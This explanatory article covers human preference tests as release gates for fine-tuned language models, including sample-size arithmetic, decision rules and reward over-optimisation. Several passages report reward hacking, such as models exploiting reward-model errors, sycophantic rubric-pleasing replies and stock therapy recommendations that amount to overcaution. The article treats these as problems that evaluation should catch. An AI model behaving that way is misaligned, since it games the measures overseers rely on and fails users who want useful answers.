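# Held-out human preference tests as a release gate for fine-tuned language models

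## What the gate is and how it works

In a held-out human preference test, people read pairs of answers from two versions of a language model and choose the answer they prefer in each pair, without knowing which version wrote which. The test becomes a release gate when the developer agrees beforehand not to release the new version if people prefer the one already in use. The developer uses the choices only for this decision and never for training, which distinguishes the gate from other uses of human judgments.

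Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model to change how it answers. After its first training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and often on scores of its own answers as well. They save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during fine-tuning. Any checkpoint could in principle replace the baseline, which is the model now in use, and the last one may not be the best. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil and English chat model from a small team, which released the checkpoint from step 700 of a training run that continued to step 1,029.

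### Scores that stand in for people

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Nothing comparable exists for a condolence letter, and there developers usually turn to a reward model, a second model trained on human choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, explain how Meta built two of them, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers to it and picked the better one, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million such comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Leaving aside a refinement for strong preferences, training makes the following quantity as small as possible over all the recorded pairs:

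loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here y₁ is the answer the annotator chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers score the same, the model's implied probability that a person prefers y₁ is 50%. If y₁ scores one point higher, that probability is 73%.

Such a score is useful because it is fast. On the largest Llama 2 model, one step of reinforcement learning used a batch of 512 answers and took about 330 seconds, and a run lasted 200 to 400 steps. That is about 100,000 to 205,000 answers in 18 to 37 hours, far more than a panel of people could read in that time. The other common substitute is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that the developer instructs to score or compare answers, often against a rubric (a list of qualities an answer should have). According to *A Survey of Large Language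 Models* (2023), model judges are used because reliable human evaluation takes many evaluators, a lot of time and a lot of money, and often cannot be reproduced. So developers rely on automated scores between releases, with good reason.

The reward model's scores are only approximate, though, and they are least accurate when two answers are close in quality. On Meta's own test comparisons, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, partly because the annotators themselves were undecided. This matters for release decisions because a candidate and its baseline usually share most of their training, so many of their answers will differ only slightly.

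Model judges have biases. In *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, annotators reviewed a model judge's scores and found them too generous on linguistic correctness, factuality and conciseness, and too strict on proactivity. The developers then made human review a regular part of choosing among fine-tuned models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blinded comparison of a trained model with its starting point on 150 pairs. The majority of four model judges preferred the trained model on 63.3% of the pairs. The majority of three human annotators preferred it on 50.7%, with more ties, so they still chose the trained model more often than the original but saw less improvement.

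Training hard against an imperfect score makes its flaws matter more. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones even though the measure is sound. An over-optimised model really does get better at earning the score, but the quality that the score stood for peaks and then declines. Later training experiments support this. New prompts alone will therefore not expose over-optimisation if the same reward model marks the answers, so people need to judge them.

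An invented case may help. Pete has a broken leg, and his cast comes off on Friday. He asks what to write on a card to Tom next door, who has taken out his bins for three weeks. One model answers:

> What a thoughtful way to show your appreciation! Here are three options. **Warm:** "Your kindness has meant the world to me during this challenging time." **Playful:** "You're wheelie the best!" **Classic:** "Thank you for your generous support." Remember, the best message comes from the heart. Would you like me to adjust the tone?

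Another answers:

> Dear Tom, three weeks of bins and I never once had to ask. The cast comes off on Friday, so the next three weeks are mine. Thank you. Pete

A rubric might give one point each for acknowledging the user's feelings, offering a choice, keeping a friendly tone and inviting a follow-up. The first answer would get four points and the second would get one. But most people in Pete's place would probably prefer the second answer, because he has one card to fill and can copy that answer straight onto it. Training makes this worse, because a compliment, three labelled options and a closing offer earn points on almost any request. A model trained against this rubric will drift towards the same openings and structures whatever the question, and its score will rise.

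### One round of the gate

Before the round begins, the developer fixes the candidate and writes down what result will block its release. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, calls automated checks of this kind promotion gates and describes choosing thresholds after seeing the results as "a reward hack on yourself". The Agaram team froze its finalist before generating any replies and set its threshold in advance, requiring a net preference (wins minus losses) of at least 10 points over its earlier preview model, with an uncertainty interval wholly above zero. The finalist passed with a score of +30 (95% interval +14.5 to +45). The gate was well run, but its judge was a language model rather than people.

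With ties split equally, a net preference of 10 points equals a win rate of 55%. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used the same threshold. A new network replaced the current best, and took over generating the training games, only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the successor, AlphaZero, which dropped that match and updated one network continually. In Go, where winning is both the training signal and the goal, AlphaZero still won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

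The prompts should be new and resemble what users ask, since the result covers only the kinds of request in the test. Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2 used about 4,000 prompts, a large number by research standards, but Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that none covered coding or reasoning. The test would therefore have missed a decline in either.

The candidate and baseline then answer every prompt with the same length limit, sampling settings, and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). These settings can decide the outcome. In Meta's first comparison, Llama 2's largest chat model won 36% of prompts against ChatGPT when both had a system prompt. When Meta repeated the comparison with the same models but no system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2's share of wins rose to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. For a release gate, it makes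 sense to use the settings that users will get.

The developer removes every label that shows where an answer came from and randomly chooses which model appears as A and which as B for each pair. The random order keeps a rater's habit of favouring the left-hand answer from systematically helping either model. The source is harder to hide fully, because a rater who uses the current product every day may recognise its phrasing, and the developer can't remove that phrasing without changing the answers being tested.

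Meta's raters saw a prompt with two answers side by side and marked which was better on a seven-point scale, from A much better to B much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Three people judged each pair; using five in earlier trials had not changed the results much. Raters agreed least when the two models were closest, which is one reason a gate needs many comparisons. The developer calculates the win rate by adding half the ties to the wins, since wins alone can make a nearly even result look like a heavy loss. Llama 2 won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so its win rate was 36 + 15.75, or just under 52%.

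Last, the developer applies the rule to decide whether the candidate replaces the baseline. The decision can be a false pass, which accepts a candidate that is worse than the baseline, or a false veto, which rejects one that is at least as good.

### Three things to keep apart

In a release gate, the prompts, the people and their recorded judgments all have to be held out, although "held-out" usually refers to data. A developer can hold out one of these but not another.

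Prompts leak most easily, because the people who train a model want to know what will be on the test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta guarded against this by giving its modelling teams no access to the human-evaluation prompts. The Agaram team had a native speaker write its prompts after the training data was final, and kept an inventory of every pretraining document so that it could search for overlaps.

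Holding out the people means using raters at the gate who did not label the training data. A reward model trained on one group's choices learns that group's taste, including whatever the group tends to overlook. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists among the method's possible pitfalls that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment. For example, if the annotators seldom check dates, training may produce confident answers with wrong dates, and the same annotators will miss those errors again at the gate. New raters help only to the extent that they overlook different things. Meta's test set for its reward models was only partly separate from the training data. The team held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations, which kept those prompts and judgments out of training, but they came from the same annotation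 effort, under the same guidelines, as the rest of the batch. The set is therefore a fair test of whether a reward model predicts those annotators' choices, but provides little evidence about anyone else's.

The recorded judgments are the most tempting of the three to reuse, because a finished round leaves thousands of careful human comparisons on realistic prompts, which a reward-model team would like to have. But adding those comparisons to the training data also adds the gate's prompts and its raters' preferences, so all three separations fail. Holding the comparisons back removes little from the data available for training. Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT used 4,173 prompts with three raters each, which gave about 12,500 ratings, less than 1% of the number of comparisons Meta had gathered for its reward models.

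### Why a veto is a different thing from training or selection

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a small calculation to argue that rejecting models with a test differs from training on it, even though the surviving model will do well on the test either way. The post is about misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from their developers'), but the arithmetic also applies to a preference gate.

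Suppose a developer has 100 ideas for training a model, 10 of which would produce a good model. A test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones, but a bad model can learn to pass it with only a slight change. If the developer trains a model on each idea without using the test, and then applies the test, 9 of the 10 good models and 9 of the 90 bad ones pass. Half of the passing models are good, compared with 10% of all the models trained. If the developer uses the test in training instead, the bad models learn the slight change. Nearly all the models then pass, and only about 10% of those that pass are good.

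The post makes the same point with a search for a French speaker. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob puts the sentence on a poster, offers a prize for a translation, and finds someone who looked it up.

The calculation has weaknesses, some of which the post acknowledges. If only 1% of ideas are good and the test passes good models just twice as often as bad ones, a pass raises the odds to only about 2%. One commenter objected that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so trying another after a rejection may gain little. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the sharp division between training measures and test measures, since an ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for what the developer wants. On that view, some proxies are better used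 in training and others better held back, and what the developer doesn't train on determines what can still be measured. This seems right, and it isn't an argument against a gate. Although human judgments are excellent training material, a developer who trained on all of them would have none left to check whether the training had worked.

Picking the candidate with the highest win rate lies somewhere between the two. It changes no weights, but it does reward luck. Take ten candidates, each exactly as good as the baseline, and give each 400 independent comparisons with no ties. Chance alone scatters their measured win rates around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the highest of the ten will come out, on average, near 54%. Nothing has improved. A developer who announces that figure has reported the best of ten draws. The remedy is to choose the finalist by some other means,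 such as automated scores, and then send that one candidate to the gate for comparisons that played no part in choosing it. (If it fails and the developer sends the runner-up, and then the next, selection comes in again by the back door.)

### Llama 2's two stages

In 2023, Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. To save money and move faster, the team chose among variants by the scores of its latest reward models, and people then checked the major versions. Touvron and colleagues justify this caution by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. As a further precaution, they scored the models with a more general reward model trained on public data. They had seen no divergence between the reward models' scores and human preferences.

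Although the model improved steadily overall, its third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines. This loss did not show up in the scores, and the team found it by reading the model's output. They then began mixing the best answers from all earlier versions into the training data, which they say dealt with the problem.

The human stage was still not a release gate. The paper gives no pass mark that a version had to reach, and the large human evaluation compared Llama 2 with other developers' models, so it did not show whether a new version was better than the last. To compare versions, Meta used the next round of annotation, in which the old and new models both answered new prompts and the annotators' choices between them gave a comparison "for free". This was a reasonable test of the new version, which had not yet trained on those choices. But the choices came from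 the same annotation process that had supplied data for its reward models, and Meta then used them to train the next reward models.

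## How many comparisons a veto needs

If the gate's pass mark were 50%, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would fail about half the time by chance. The developer therefore has to decide how far below 50% a result must fall before it counts as a loss, and that depends on the number of comparisons in the test.

Let p be the candidate's true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons it would win if raters could go on judging prompts of the same kind forever. A real round has n comparisons and gives only an estimate of p. Leave ties out for now, and assume that the comparisons are independent, so that one result gives no clue to the next. Each comparison scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n of them divides the variance by n, and the square root of that is the standard error, roughly the distance by which luck moves the estimate away from p:

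standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every evaluation score. When the win rate p is near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for 100 comparisons and 2.5 points for 400, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

Now suppose the developer will veto a candidate only if its result would be surprisingly low for a model as good as the baseline. A one-sided test at 5% puts the cut-off where an equal candidate would fall below it 5% of the time. On the bell curve that such averages follow, this point is 1.645 standard errors below 50%:

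cut-off = 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.5 / √n

That limits false vetoes. The test must also catch candidates that really are worse, and its chance of doing so is its power. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, illustrate power with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people will reveal a significant difference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. To reach it, the cut-off must lie 0.842 standard errors above the candidate's true win rate:

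cut-off = p + 0.842 × √( p(1 − p) ) / √n

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = [ ( 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √( p(1 − p) ) ) / ( 0.5 − p ) ]²

For a true win rate of 45%, the numerator is 0.8225 + 0.4189 = 1.2414. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.83, and squaring that gives 616.4, so the gate needs 617 comparisons. A win rate of 40% needs only 153, and one of 48% needs 3,864. Reducing the shortfall from 50% by a factor of five, from 10 points to 2, therefore increases the number of comparisons about 25-fold. Even with the required number of comparisons, the gate lets through one in five candidates with the corresponding win rate.

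Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a stricter standard of 90% power and a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. This requires about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin (the distance from 50%), or 1,051 judgments for a 5-point margin. Lee also measured margins on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments that had a clear winner, six were within 10 points of even. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which would take about 506 judgments to detect. The margin between a candidate and its own baseline is probably even smaller.

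Lee suggests estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate from 50 judgments implies a full test of 731 judgments. But the standard error of that pilot is 7 points, so the true win rate could easily be 45% or 65%. It seems safer for the developer to choose the smallest loss worth stopping a release for and size the test to detect it.

### Three rules for the same result

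The cut-off above applies to a rule that vetoes a candidate only if the evidence shows it is worse (the harm rule). A developer could instead release a candidate only if the evidence shows it is not worse by more than a set margin (the margin rule), or only if the evidence shows it is better (the improvement rule).

Suppose a candidate wins 47% of 300 independent comparisons, and the margin is 5 points. The standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 300), or 2.9 points, and 1.645 times that is 4.7 points. The win rate therefore has a lower bound of 42.3% and an upper bound of 51.7%.

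- Under the harm rule the candidate passes, because the upper bound is above 50%. The test has not ruled out that the two models are equal.
- Under the margin rule it fails, because the lower bound is below 45%.
- Under the improvement rule it fails, because the lower bound is below 50%.

The table gives the approximate chance of release under each rule, with 300 comparisons, for candidates of different true quality.

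| Rule | True win rate 45% | True win rate 50% | True win rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rule | 47% | 95% | over 99% |
| Margin rule (5 points) | 5% | 54% | 97% |
| Improvement rule | under 1% | 5% | 53% |

The harm rule puts the risk on users because it releases a candidate when the evidence is unclear. It also rewards a developer for testing less. A candidate with a true win rate of 45% would pass about 83% of the time with 50 comparisons, but only 20% of the time with 617. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) works through a similar case, in which an update is 0.20 worse on some score, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks only detected harm releases this update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a margin rule.

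The margin rule moves most of the risk to the developer, who will lose good candidates if the test is small. With 300 comparisons, a candidate equal to the baseline passes about half the time, and it needs about 615 for an 80% chance. Users still bear some risk, because the rule tolerates a small loss. In medicine this kind of test is called a non-inferiority test, and drug developers use it for treatments that have some other advantage, such as fewer side effects. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, stress that the trial must specify the margin and that the whole confidence interval must lie above it.

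The margin should depend on how much worse a model users will tolerate, which statistics can't determine. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, object that the usual practice favours new drugs, because a slightly worse one counts as non-inferior while one that is better by the same small amount can count as superior. Release tests could favour new models in the same way, and small losses tolerated over successive releases can add up.

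Under the improvement rule, the developer bears nearly all the risk, because an equal candidate fails 95% of the time, even if it is cheaper to run or safer. The Agaram team used a rule of this type when it required an interval wholly above zero. AlphaGo Zero's threshold was in effect another, since a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games, which an equal network would do only about 2% of the time.

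The margin rule looks like the best default for a gate meant to protect users from a model they like less, because a developer can't pass it by collecting too little evidence. The harm rule is defensible if the developer also commits to a minimum number of comparisons, but it offers little protection otherwise.

### Comparisons that count for less than one

All these figures are correct only if the comparisons are independent, which they seldom are in human tests. Three raters who judge the same pair of answers react to the same flaws, so their choices tend to agree. A rater who dislikes bullet points will mark them down on every prompt. In both cases, the later judgments add less information than the first.

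The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments in each cluster, such as those that share a prompt, and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which applies the formula to students taught in groups, reports that most correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, though the range is wide.

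If three raters judge each of 100 prompts and judgments of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the 300 judgments are equivalent to about 214 independent ones. Shared raters can reduce the effective sample size more, because one rater may judge many pairs. If ten people make 60 judgments each and the correlation within a rater is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95. The 600 judgments are then equivalent to about 152 independent ones, which is roughly enough to detect a win rate of 40%, although the developer may think the test can detect 45%.

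Measured effects vary a good deal. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on reading tests with several questions about each passage. On one test, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, a design effect of about nine. On another, it increased the standard error by only 10%. Lee found almost no effect from shared prompts on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and rarely repeat one. But Lee checked only prompts, and a frequent voter's taste could still influence all of their votes.

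Lee also considers the case where all the judgments in a test are correlated, which shared instructions might cause. If the correlation is ρ, the judgments are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, however many the developer collects. Even a correlation of 0.001 sets the limit at 1,000, so a test that needs 1,051 independent judgments can't reach its target.

It is best to use a new prompt for each comparison where possible and to spread the work over many raters. For Llama 2, Meta had three raters judge each prompt, which was less efficient than using three times as many prompts with one rater each. This hardly mattered because the test was so large. Even if the three ratings for each prompt counted as one judgment, 4,173 prompts would be enough to detect a win rate of 48%, ignoring any correlation from shared raters.

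Both models should answer the same prompts, so that neither gets an easier set. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared using the same inputs for both systems with using different inputs for each. On six sets of translation-contest data, they found that using the same inputs was generally more efficient.

Ties also reduce the information in a test. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons and call 300 of them ties, and the candidate wins 315 of the other 700. Its win rate is 46.5% if the developer splits the ties equally, or 45% if the developer discards them. The evidence against the candidate is the same either way, provided the standard error allows for the ties. With a share t of ties, the variance of one comparison falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p) − t/4, so using the simple formula on all 1,000 comparisons would overstate the uncertainty.

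If raters call 30% of comparisons ties, a developer who needs 617 clear choices must collect about 881 judgments. Lee discards ties and therefore describes the resulting sample sizes as a best case. Lee also finds that ties are most common when two models are close. When each tie counts as half a win, a 45% win rate means 45 wins and 55 losses per 100 comparisons if there are no ties, but 30 wins and 40 losses if 30% are ties. In the second case, the model loses a larger share of the comparisons in which raters could tell the answers apart.

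### Losses that an average hides

Suppose one request in ten is in Hindi, and the candidate has a true win rate of 51% on the other requests and 40% on the Hindi ones. Its overall win rate is 49.9%, and no overall test of a practical size would stop it. A test of 300 comparisons would include about 30 in Hindi, which gives roughly a 29% chance of detecting the Hindi loss. An 80% chance requires 153 Hindi comparisons. To get that many, the developer can collect 1,530 comparisons in the natural proportions, or add extra Hindi prompts and give them less weight in the overall figure.

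Under the harm rule, each additional subgroup is another chance to veto a good candidate by accident. With ten independent subgroups tested at 5%, a candidate equal to the baseline on all of them would fail at least one about 40% of the time. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence of harm in each subgroup, but that lets more harmful candidates through. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model with 32 subgroups and 512 test examples in each, where one subgroup's loss was just over the tolerated limit. The harm rule with this correction released the model in 99.7% of trials, while a margin rule applied to every subgroup released it in 2.6%. Such a small excess is hard for any test to detect, but the margin rule's error rate still stayed within its 5% limit.

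The margin rule needs no such correction, because a harmful model is released only if the harmed subgroup passes, and the chance of that is already at most 5%. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) reach the same conclusion about Spotify's product experiments, in which certain measures must not get worse. However, they also show that power needs correcting. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent subgroups, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten.

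A gate can therefore be safe and still block every new model. Zhang and colleagues tested their gate on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. It returned the old model in every run, including those in a second experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. A developer with a limited number of raters would do better to choose the three or four subgroups that matter most and collect enough comparisons for each.

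### Looking at the results early

A developer with a launch date will want to check results as they arrive. Stopping as soon as they look decisive makes a false finding more likely, because each check is another opportunity for a decisive-looking result to appear by chance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the probability of a false finding for two equally good treatments and a two-sided test at 5%. It rises to 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten.

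Under the harm rule, stopping the test at the first significant loss produces too many false vetoes, while stopping at the first pass under the margin or improvement rule produces too many false passes. The second abuse is more likely because the person watching the results usually wants to release the model.

The standard correction is to fix the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each. In Pocock's version, the 5% threshold becomes 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten. Pocock illustrates this with a lymphoma trial that had five planned looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have been significant at 5% in a single test, but it missed the 1.58% threshold, and Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

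Another common scheme, O'Brien–Fleming, sets very strict thresholds early and relaxes them towards the end, so a test that runs its full length needs only a slightly larger sample than one with no early looks. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one early look under this scheme raised the maximum sample from 500 per group to at most 519. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) offers p-values that stay valid whenever the test stops, so developers can check results continuously. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are too cautious when the test has a fixed deadline.

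Checking results at planned points can save a lot of time. Perini and colleagues at Meta designed thresholds for daily checks and applied them to about 2,000 online product experiments. The average length fell from 14 days to about 8, with error rates close to their targets. They warn that the guarantee on error rates fails if people ignore a signal to stop. A team that sees its candidate fail and then collects a little more data gives it an extra chance to pass. Pocock advises some secrecy about interim results, which for a gate would mean hiding the running total from the raters and the team that trained the candidate.

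### How large published tests are

Many published human evaluations are too small to detect the differences they are meant to measure. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons in 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing, where raters had scored a new model and the best existing one on a scale. In 69% of the comparisons, raters saw 100 items or fewer. The most common design was 100 items with three raters each. Simulations based on several larger datasets suggested that, with typical variation between raters and items, this design has adequate power only if the models differ by at least a fifth of the scale.

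These figures come from rating scales, so they don't carry over directly to choices between two answers, but the general problem does. Card and colleagues point out that when a small test finds a significant difference, it is likely to exaggerate the true difference and may even get its direction wrong. For example, in a gate with 100 independent comparisons, the harm rule vetoes a candidate only if its measured win rate is below about 41.8%. A candidate with a true win rate of 45% would fail about a quarter of the time, and each time its measured win rate would be at least 8 points below 50%, when the true gap is 5 points.

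There has been little sign of improvement since. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. None reported a power calculation, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. The median sample was 170. If those were independent comparisons between two models, they would reliably detect a win rate of about 40% but miss most smaller losses. Another audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), found that the share of cases with no stated number of raters per item rose from 31% in 2018–2021 to 37% in 2022–2025. Without that number, a reader can't work out a design effect. Companies may test more carefully in private than researchers do in papers, but many people who build release gates will have learned these research habits.

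Mei and colleagues also found that only about half the papers gave any reason for choosing the qualities that raters judged. A larger sample can't make up for that, because the formula treats every choice as correct and estimates only how far chance might have shifted the total. If raters skim and tend to pick the longer answer, or enjoy flattery that would annoy them after a week, a test with 3,864 comparisons will pass a long-winded or flattering candidate more reliably than one with 153.

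## Training experiments in which scores rise and human preference falls

A preference gate is worth paying for only if training can raise a model's score while making people like its answers less. Researchers at OpenAI showed with human raters in 2020 that this can happen, though on models far weaker than today's. Most later experiments replaced the raters with another model, which made it cheap to trace both changes in detail but didn't establish how closely people would agree with that model's judgments.

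### When people judge the results

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. Hired raters compared pairs of summaries, the team trained a reward model on their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the summariser to earn a higher reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

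Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. A smaller β weakens this penalty, so the model can move further from the starting model to raise its score.

At ordinary settings the method worked, and human preference rose along with the scores. Raters preferred summaries from a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally fine-tuned model ten times its size.

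To find where this would fail, the team then trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, weakening the penalty each time, and asked raters to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the raters' preference for the models' summaries fell short of what the reward model predicted, then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

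The over-trained summaries share much of their wording. Whether the post is about a broken fridge or an unpaid share of the rent, someone "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and the summary ends with a misspelt plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the rough gist of each post survives. The plea may appear because the reward model favoured it. When the team added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries, one of its smaller reward models scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, although the posts came from a forum where people don't ask for advice.

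These raters were the project's own, so they were not held out from the training data as a gate requires. The damage was so obvious that this hardly mattered, but it would matter more for a candidate that differs only slightly from its baseline. The same paper's agreement figures are less reassuring for such close comparisons. On summaries from the conventionally fine-tuned model, the larger reward model agreed with individual raters 69.7% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, those figures fell to 62.3% and about 60%. Agreement between raters and ROUGE, an older automated score that counts words shared with a reference summary, fell from 57% to 50%, the level expected by chance. A developer who checked an automated score against human judgments of an earlier model therefore can't assume that it still works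 on a new candidate.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) studied models that follow general instructions. As these models earned more reward, their win rate with human annotators first rose and then fell.

In the other experiment, described in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) compare versions of a chat assistant saved at various points in its training. The assistant improved a good deal, but the crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions. The score therefore measured an improvement inaccurately, which is a milder fault than the one Stiennon and colleagues found.

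Earlier in the Anthropic project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to training that optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A stock reply easily scores well on harmlessness, and the data contained little to show what a better reply would look like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

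Lambert counts it as over-optimisation when training makes a model feel wordier, more rigid or more sycophantic, even if no score shows the change and there is no measurable exploitation of the reward model. If this is right, plotting one automated score against another will miss some of the cases a release gate is meant to catch.

### Where the turning point lies

Measuring how quickly over-optimisation sets in requires thousands of human judgments at many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by simulating the human judges. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then tuned language models against a proxy and measured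 how the gold score changed.

The experiments used two methods to optimize against the proxy, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The model generates n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimization against the proxy.

Gao and colleagues measured how far either method had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when the tuned model gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two come apart. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

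KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that these two curves fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how much early optimisation helps and β how fast the benefit wears off. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in the summarisation experiment.) The original model scores zero. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

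Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n (these values are invented). The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. This corresponds to a KL of 4, or about 147 answers per prompt. The gold score there is α²/(4β) = 1.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
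| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

All the while the proxy's own score keeps going up, because choosing from more answers can only raise the highest score.

In this example, the model at n = 60,000 is well past its best but still scores 0.66 above the original. It would probably pass a gate that uses the original as the baseline, and would fail only against a baseline near the peak. A gate protects users from a model worse than the one they have, but it will often let through a candidate that was better a week earlier in its training. To find the better version, the developer has to compare checkpoints with one another.

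For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The gold score then declines more gradually, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. But KL is a poor way to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning uses much more of it for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much alike. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human raters judged the two methods about equal in quality at the same average reward.

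The curves are averages, and scores on individual prompts are much less regular. One of the paper's prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with nearly four times the sponge answer's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A developer who read only a few outputs could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's quality.

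#### Why the score turns

Random error in the proxy score can't explain the decline in human preference. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then the real share of any apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If quality and noise have equal variance, half the gain is real. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better model.

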